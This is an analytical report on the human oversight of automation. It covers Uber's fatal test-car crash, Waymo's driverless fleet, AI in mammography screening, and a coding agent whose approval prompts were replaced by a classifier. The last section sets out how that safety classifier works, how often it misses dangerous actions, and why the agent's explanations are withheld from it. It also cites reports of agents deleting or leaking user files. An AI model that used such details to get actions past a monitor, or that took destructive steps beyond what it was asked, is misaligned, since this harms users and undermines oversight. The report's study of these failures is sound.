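The reviewer in the contracting model works only for money. Real reviewers may also take pride in their work, want a good reputation and fear blame. These motives could be why Dell'Acqua's recruiters kept reading applications when they had little to gain.

Blame works like the $500 fine, except that an employer can impose it. Suppose a missed error would cost the reviewer a job worth $50,000 more to them than the next best one. In the worked example, that threat alone would keep effort at 0.5 or higher until the error rate fell to one in 100,000. If the employer traced only one missed error in a hundred back to the reviewer, the threat would stop being enough once the error rate fell to one in 1,000. Blame can therefore delay incentive collapse for a long time in work where errors come to light, such as surgery. It does much less in hiring, where nobody finds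 out how good a rejected candidate would have been. It can also make reviewers overrule correct outputs to protect themselves.

Pride could motivate reviewers for longer than pay, because someone who checks from a sense of duty doesn't need to expect an error. The Wharton summary warns managers that professional norms alone won't keep reviewers attentive when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but a model in which reviewers care only about pay can't establish it.

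*Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) does include conscientiousness in its model of academic peer review, where reviewers earn little or nothing. At first, only conscientious people accept invitations to review, and they read the papers. Once AI can write a plausible report, less conscientious people accept too and submit the AI's report as their own. The journal then has more reviewers, but a smaller share of them read the paper. As AI reports become more convincing, some of the conscientious reviewers also stop reading the papers. An employer who relies on pride therefore needs a way to tell which reviewers are still checking. Planted errors could provide one, even if the employer never pays a bonus for catching them.

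## Driverless cars: from two test operators to none

An employer can also film reviewers to check whether they are paying attention. Uber did this in its self-driving test cars, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show. Uber had cut from two operators per car to one a few months earlier. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat.

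### Uber drops the second operator

Uber put two operators in each of its test cars, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual that the car did or encountered.

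In September and October 2017, Uber went from two operators per car to one, giving both jobs to the person behind the wheel. A new tablet had made the note-taking simpler, and the change let Uber run more cars. Some employees had safety concerns, according to a New York Times report cited by Fortune (2018).

Operators were supposed to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. According to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, they worked eight- to ten-hour shifts on repetitive loops with few breaks, and one found it "easy to get complacent". The operator in the Tempe crash had completed her route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, once for 26.5 seconds.

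| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing yet | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and labelled her a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Kept changing the label between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision but held off braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
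| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to expect this.

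The one-second delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing hard braking. Uber relied on the operator to brake during that second, but the car didn't signal to her when it began. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. The software also kept reclassifying an object in the road for about three seconds without alerting anyone, so this was not selective automation.

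An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a lack of measures against automation complacency, a problem that laboratory studies had documented 25 years earlier.

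A second operator in the next seat would have seen the phone, but might not have caught much else that the first operator missed. In Skitka's experiments, a second crew member caught hardly any extra errors, and Uber's second operator had a laptop to look at. Uber's managers seldom checked the camera recordings unless someone reported a possible violation. Operators were encouraged to report each other, so when Uber removed the second operator, it also removed the person best placed to make a report. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who did check recordings found 18 operators breaking the phone rule and fired nine of them.

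Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking during autonomous driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This standard system would probably have done more good than the distracted operator Uber relied on.

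Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed that December with two people in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and created a separate safety department. A year later, it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. The operator eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

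### How Waymo removed the driver

In October 2020, the month it opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public, Waymo published a record of 6.1 million miles, nearly all of them driven with a trained operator at the wheel. To estimate what the operators contributed, it simulated what the car would have done each time if the operator had not taken over. It counted 18 actual collisions or minor contacts and 29 more that the operators had prevented, and it expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

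The operators therefore prevented about one contact every 210,000 miles. If an operator costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 mph, each prevented contact cost about $420,000. Few minor collisions are worth that much to prevent. But 6.1 million miles is too few to show how often an operator would prevent a death, since about one person dies per 80 million miles driven in the US. Waymo also ran the simulations itself.

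Removing the driver also required permission in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deploying cars for public use, and a second agency licenses passenger services. Arizona required much less at the time of the Tempe crash. Companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that they met certain conditions, but the state had no process for verifying that they did. Uber didn't have to send a statement because its cars had someone inside.

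Federal safety assessments were voluntary. In 2019, the NTSB counted 62 developers with California testing permits, but only 16 that had submitted an assessment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory and having NHTSA evaluate them.

### The safety record without a driver

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 injury crashes. Combined with the 82% figure, that implies about 185 injury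 crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance.

An independent study also favours Waymo, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared crash rates over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Austin seems to have been an exception, judging by the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

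If Waymo's figures are right, it is hard to justify employing safety drivers to prevent injuries. The cars have about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, which at 15 mph is about 50 years of full-time work for one operator. At $30 an hour, operators would cost about $3 million per injury crash prevented, even if they prevented every one. They would prevent fewer, because some of these crashes are other drivers' fault and nobody stays alert for an event that comes once in 50 years.

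Deaths are harder to assess. Showing with 95% confidence that a car kills people less often than human drivers do would take about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet would need more than a year to drive that far at its February 2026 rate of four million miles a week. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

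Tesla took its staff out of the car with a much shorter record. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and it offered the first rides without one in January 2026. Seven months with a small fleet can show whether a car has far more minor crashes than human drivers, but it reveals almost nothing about deaths. Waymo's crash descriptions were public, but Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep its own confidential, so outsiders couldn't judge even its minor crashes well.

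### People who answer the car's questions

Waymo's cars still get help from people. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a request to a remote assistance agent, who gives advice but doesn't drive. Waymo told Congress in a letter that the car can reject this advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but at the time of the letter they had done so only in training.

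Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. All must hold a driver's licence and pass background checks and drug tests. Futurism reports that roughly half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

Using agents costs far less than putting a safety driver in every car. Waymo hasn't published what it pays its agents, but suppose that they and safety drivers both cost $30 an hour. Safety drivers for four million miles a week would cost about $8 million, while keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would cost about $350,000. That is less than a dollar for each of the 400,000 rides Waymo was giving each week. These figures leave out the staff who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

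The ratio of remote agents to cars works only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many asked an agent for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and some cars waited in the street, adding to the congestion. A safety driver in each car could have handled the dark signals without waiting for an agent.

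Remote help is also weaker than review because an agent who waits for questions can't catch an error that the car doesn't detect. It is a form of selective automation, which depends on the car's software estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If driving software does this as badly as GPT-5-mini did in Xu and colleagues' experiment, its worst mistakes will never reach an agent.

US Senator Ed Markey has investigated remote assistance at seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla. His office asked how often people intervene, where they work and how long the connection to the car takes. In its report, the office argues that a car with nobody inside needs much stricter safeguards for remote help than one with a human backup at the wheel. The office has since called on NHTSA to investigate and announced that Markey is working on legislation.

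### California takes back the freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order restricts both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

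Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, although the order covered only California. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City service continued, with more than half a million rides a week. On freeways, Waymo went back to testing with specialists behind the wheel.

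Nobody was hurt in these incidents and the cars hit nothing, so a count of crashes would not include them. A car that enters a closed lane can kill a road worker, but a company that judged its software only by injuries would not discover the problem until someone was hurt. The 270 million miles are also a poor guide to freeway safety, because passengers had been able to take freeway trips for less than eight months of that period, and the service was suspended for part of that time.

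In that earlier suspension, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May 2026. It made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the DMV found that the cars kept entering construction zones, which it called "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, as one would expect of software. A single correction can also protect the whole fleet, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of drivers. But the correction has to work, and the one made after the May incidents apparently didn't. Operators in the cars could have steered them away from the closure while engineers looked for a better fix.

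### Who oversees a car with nobody in it?

When Waymo removed its operators, it moved human oversight from the individual car to the fleet. Engineers look for patterns in the driving data, remote agents answer questions, and federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. A fault can lead to a recall, which for a driverless car usually means a software update. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some had driven past stopped school buses. A regulator can also withdraw permission, as the freeway order shows.

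People can still monitor the cars and stop them, which counts as human oversight, but they respond more slowly. In Tempe, a person needed to react within two to four seconds. California's DMV acted six days after the cars entered the closure near Burlingame, which was quick for a government agency. Oversight of the fleet can prevent later accidents but can't stop one in progress, so it adequately replaces an operator only when the car rarely needs a person to intervene. According to Waymo's figures, that is true in cities, but the DMV decided it wasn't yet true on freeways.

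Fleet oversight also depends on someone noticing errors. Road crews, police and other drivers could see the freeway incidents, and one driver's video of the car passing the Highway Patrol spread on social media. Much of the other evidence comes from Waymo, which holds the driving data and analyses its own safety record. An operator in the car also works for the company. The regulator can at least compare the company's account with reports from the public.

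Waymo saves the wages of its safety drivers and pays for the remote agents, while taxpayers fund the regulators and the police officers who deal with cars that get stranded or can't handle a situation. Road workers and other drivers bear part of the risk without having chosen to ride in the car. If a regulator can close the freeways to Waymo, a dangerous mistake costs the company revenue even when nobody gets hurt. In the break-even rule, this moves the private loss from an uncaught error closer to the social loss.

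Uber faced less of this pressure in 2017. Arizona didn't require the company to apply for permission to test or to explain how it would keep its operators attentive, so Uber could go from two operators per car to one by changing its own staffing policy. The state suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

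## Breast-cancer screening: replacing one of two readers

Uber went from two test operators to one without measuring what the second had contributed. European breast-screening programmes also have two people look for a rare event. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, Swedish researchers tested what happens when AI takes over most of the second person's work.

### What the second reader adds and costs

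In most organised screening programmes in Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a practice called double reading. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a scan in Norway usually goes to a consensus or arbitration meeting if either radiologist finds something suspicious. The meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Germany also requires two independent readings, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

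The second reader catches some cancers that the first one misses, and arbitration filters out some false alarms. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled the older studies and estimated that double reading with arbitration increased the number of cancers found by 2% to 15% and reduced recalls by 4% to 8%.

But double reading needs twice the labour, and nearly all the scans are normal. Suppose two readers find five cancers per 1,000 women, 8% more than one reader would find. The second reader then finds one extra cancer in about 2,700 readings. At $10 a reading, that is $27,000 per cancer, which many health systems would gladly pay. Finding enough radiologists is harder. European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle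 to staff it.

Two readers also miss many cancers. The German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

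Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

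| | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, both in the interim report on the first 80,033 women and in the full trial. Moving roughly nine scans in ten from two readings to one would reduce the workload by about that much.

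Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, matter most here because they include the ones that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). AI-supported reading narrowly met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers.

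The gain in detection is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up over the next two years. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and detecting those is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

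MASAI compared AI plus one or two radiologists with two radiologists who had no AI. It did not test AI without a radiologist or a single radiologist without AI. It therefore supports the premise that reviewers add less when AI is used, but only for the second reader. How much the remaining radiologist added to the AI is unknown.

### When the AI is the second reader

A programme can instead keep one radiologist for every scan and use AI as the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers found in that time, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and wrongly flagged slightly more healthy women. In a simulation, using it as the second reader increased cancer detection by 17.7%.

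Reading time fell by 32% in that simulation, less than the half one might expect from removing one of two readers. One likely reason is that someone still has to settle disagreements. In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that sorting scans by risk consistently halves the workload, while replacing the second reader "may simply displace labour to the arbitration room". According to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026), a UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing the replacement in practice.

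The AI also has to be set up for each place that uses it. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect patients, they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a scan because the scans differed too much from the earlier ones. Software updates can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. This is an improvement, but it also means a score of 9 no longer carries the same risk.

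### No radiologist for low-risk scans

The best evidence on removing both readers comes from the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes. Researchers applied two strategies to the same scans from 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, Transpara classified scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

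| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk scans |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers with about a third of the labour. It also recalled more women, too many to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading.

The extra cancers were found among the riskier scans, which people still read, now with AI support. Clearing scans without a radiologist can't add detections, because it can only miss cancers. Among the 19,917 scans that the AI cleared alone, it missed 11 cancers that the standard readers found. This didn't harm those women, because radiologists had read their scans anyway. The count excludes cancers that both the AI and the standard readers missed, and the paired design could not measure interval cancers.

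The break-even rule can be used to decide whether a radiologist should read the low-risk scans. If one radiologist had read all 19,917 and found ten of the 11 cancers, they would have needed about 2,000 readings per cancer, compared with 2,700 for the second reader in the earlier example. Programme managers who think the second reader is worth the money might therefore want to keep one radiologist on the low-risk scans too. The argument for removing that radiologist is stronger where radiologists are scarce and could find more cancers elsewhere, or where human reading of low-risk scans causes many needless recalls.

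Nine of the 11 missed cancers were on scans made by tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. A retrospective study of 30,724 such scans in Norway was more encouraging. It estimated that AI triage could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, according to Yao and Chae (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. But a retrospective study can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only scans from the riskier group.

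### The first approved product

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The certification covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read all remaining scans (Constantin 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). Constantin also notes that the company's headline study tested a different mode, in which radiologists still read the scans that the AI considered normal.

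Vara is the first such product for breast screening, but other medical AI systems worked without a specialist before it. The EU cleared Oxipit's ChestLink to report some chest X-rays in 2022, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. In the US, a system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease met targets set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a trial of 900 people. Sánchez reports that it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

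Vara's system monitors changes in the mammography equipment and daily indicators of the AI's performance. If any indicator goes outside its limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan, according to the trade site RT Medical. This keeps some human oversight without a human in the loop, but it has two weaknesses. A missed cancer may not come to light for two years, so the daily indicators can show if the AI is clearing an unusual number of scans, but not whether it is clearing the wrong ones. The fallback also requires enough radiologists to take back all the scans at short notice. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload would have the same problem as Waymo's remote agents when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

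The certificate allows screening programmes to use the system but doesn't oblige them to. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* states that any rollout depends on national guidelines, and Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous reading right away. Professional support so far is mostly for AI that works alongside radiologists. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel of the organization took the MASAI results as confirmation that AI-supported reading has a future in screening.

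American regulators have been slower. The FDA had authorised nothing comparable in breast imaging when Vara announced its certificate, according to RT Medical. In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review, to an AI that drafts chest X-ray reports, as reported in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Radiology practices were then using such tools only in research studies, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

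Years ago, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, arguing that nobody had established how to show that an algorithm would work across different hospitals (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). Google's system needed recalibration, which suggests that their concern was reasonable. The ACR has since turned to supervising how hospitals use AI. In December 2026 it launched an accreditation programme that will assess how radiology facilities choose, deploy and monitor their AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

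### Why AI advice did not help other radiologists

In contrast to MASAI's results, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that radiologists do not always do better with AI. Agarwal and Moehring ran this study with Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz before their fact-checking experiments with Wolitzky. Professional radiologists used chest X-rays to estimate the probability that patients had various conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

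The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, while showing them the clinical history did. High-confidence predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy and uncertain ones reduced it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Radiologists also took longer with the AI.

The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also counted the evidence in the X-ray twice, by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading when both were based on the same image, a mistake called correlation neglect. Given these mistakes, the researchers concluded that it would usually be best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice.

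Two differences between the studies could reconcile MASAI with this. MASAI's AI gave advice, but it also decided how many radiologists read each scan, and the benefit of doing that doesn't depend on how well radiologists weigh advice. The tasks differed too. A radiologist who has overlooked a small tumour can look again when software points to it, whereas a number such as "40% likely" gives them nothing new to look at. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

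Doctors had similar trouble using AI advice in a randomised trial using written cases, which Sánchez reviews. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But radiologists can also trust AI too much. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez cites, their accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so automation bias can cancel out some of the benefit of using AI.

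### Do doctors lose the skill?

Doctors who use AI every day may get worse at working without it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. AI that highlights possible growths on the video helps doctors find them. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't.

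Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

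A change in the patients or the working conditions is a more serious possibility, since patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The centres also became much busier, going from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Given how much AI helped in the randomised trials, this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed.

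Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to waiting for the software to highlight something, in which case they might recover quickly. Sánchez seems right to treat the result as a signal that needs testing. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it. Screening programmes that rely on radiologists as a fallback have good reason to fund such a study.

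### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

One reason is that hospitals order more scans when scans become cheaper and faster to read. Mousa notes that this happened when they switched from film to digital images. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that academic radiologists' workload in the US rose by 60% between 2008 and 2020, while the number of new trainees did not keep up. Patients have been waiting longer for results, so hospitals can use the time AI saves to clear the backlog before they cut any jobs.

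In a study Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI cut reading by 44%, as in MASAI, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time. If workload grew by about 4% a year, as it does in the US, it would take up that freed time in four or five years.

Payment rules affect which readers a health system can drop. A public screening programme in Europe that pays for two readings saves money directly when it needs only one. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second reader to remove. Federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret the mammogram, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays a professional fee for that interpretation. A hospital that let AI read alone would save the cost of the radiologist but lose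 the fee.

Insurers can also pay for technology that adds nothing. Medicare began paying extra in 2002 for an older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and most American clinics adopted it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues found in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015) that the software did not improve accuracy. Organisations can therefore keep something useless when someone else pays for it, which is consistent with the premise that they drop what is unprofitable.

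Malpractice liability protects the radiologist's role too. Mousa reports that some insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, so an unreviewed reading is a risk for the hospital. But AI also makes it riskier for a radiologist to disagree with it. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) presented mock jurors with the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided against the radiologist when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% when there was no AI. A radiologist who fears such a lawsuit may recall a patient whenever the AI suggests it, even when fairly sure that the AI is wrong.

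None of these reasons for employing radiologists guarantees that a radiologist will look at any particular scan. If the number of scans doubles and AI clears half of them alone, radiologists will read as many as before, but half the patients will have a result that no doctor has checked.

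## Coding agents: approval prompts replaced by an automated check

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed a default setting so that an automated check took over most of the approvals its coding agent had been requesting from software developers at each step. Anthropic had already measured how many mistakes people were catching. It needed no outside permission for the change, unlike Vara, which needed a European certificate before its software could clear a mammogram without a radiologist.

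### What the developer approves

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it work on a computer. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits code, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses its next step. One session can include hundreds of steps, and the agent usually has the same access to the computer as the developer.

A permission prompt pauses the agent's work until the developer approves or rejects one particular step, typically a command. Developers can also review the finished code, usually as a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that someone reads before adding them to the shared code.

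The two checks catch different errors. A reviewer of finished code can catch a wrong tax rate, which does no harm until somebody uses the program. But if the agent deletes a folder of family photos or uploads a password while it works, the harm comes before there is any finished code to review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user recovered from the harm, 40% involved some permanent loss. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A fully attentive developer could miss that danger, so the detection rate depends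 on the prompt as well as the person. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often prompts prevented harm.

### From prompts to auto mode

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. For many users, the realistic alternative to an automated check was no check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

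Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder freely, because reading changes nothing and developers can usually undo the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow them. It first makes a quick check and flags the action if in doubt. It then reasons about flagged actions at greater length before making a final decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the developer for approval.

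The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out so that the agent could not argue the classifier into approving something dangerous.

The longer second look reduced false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a pull request is not permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement on having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every approval prompt carefully.

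In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another setting could keep it, and large organisations had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems that customers depend on. According to *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval.

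### One dangerous command per session

The main evidence for the new default is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

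Anthropic published enough figures to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The two are therefore complementary, but adding people raises the share caught by only 0.6 percentage points.

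People were also less useful than expected from their 13.6% detection rate. They caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 expected at that rate. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

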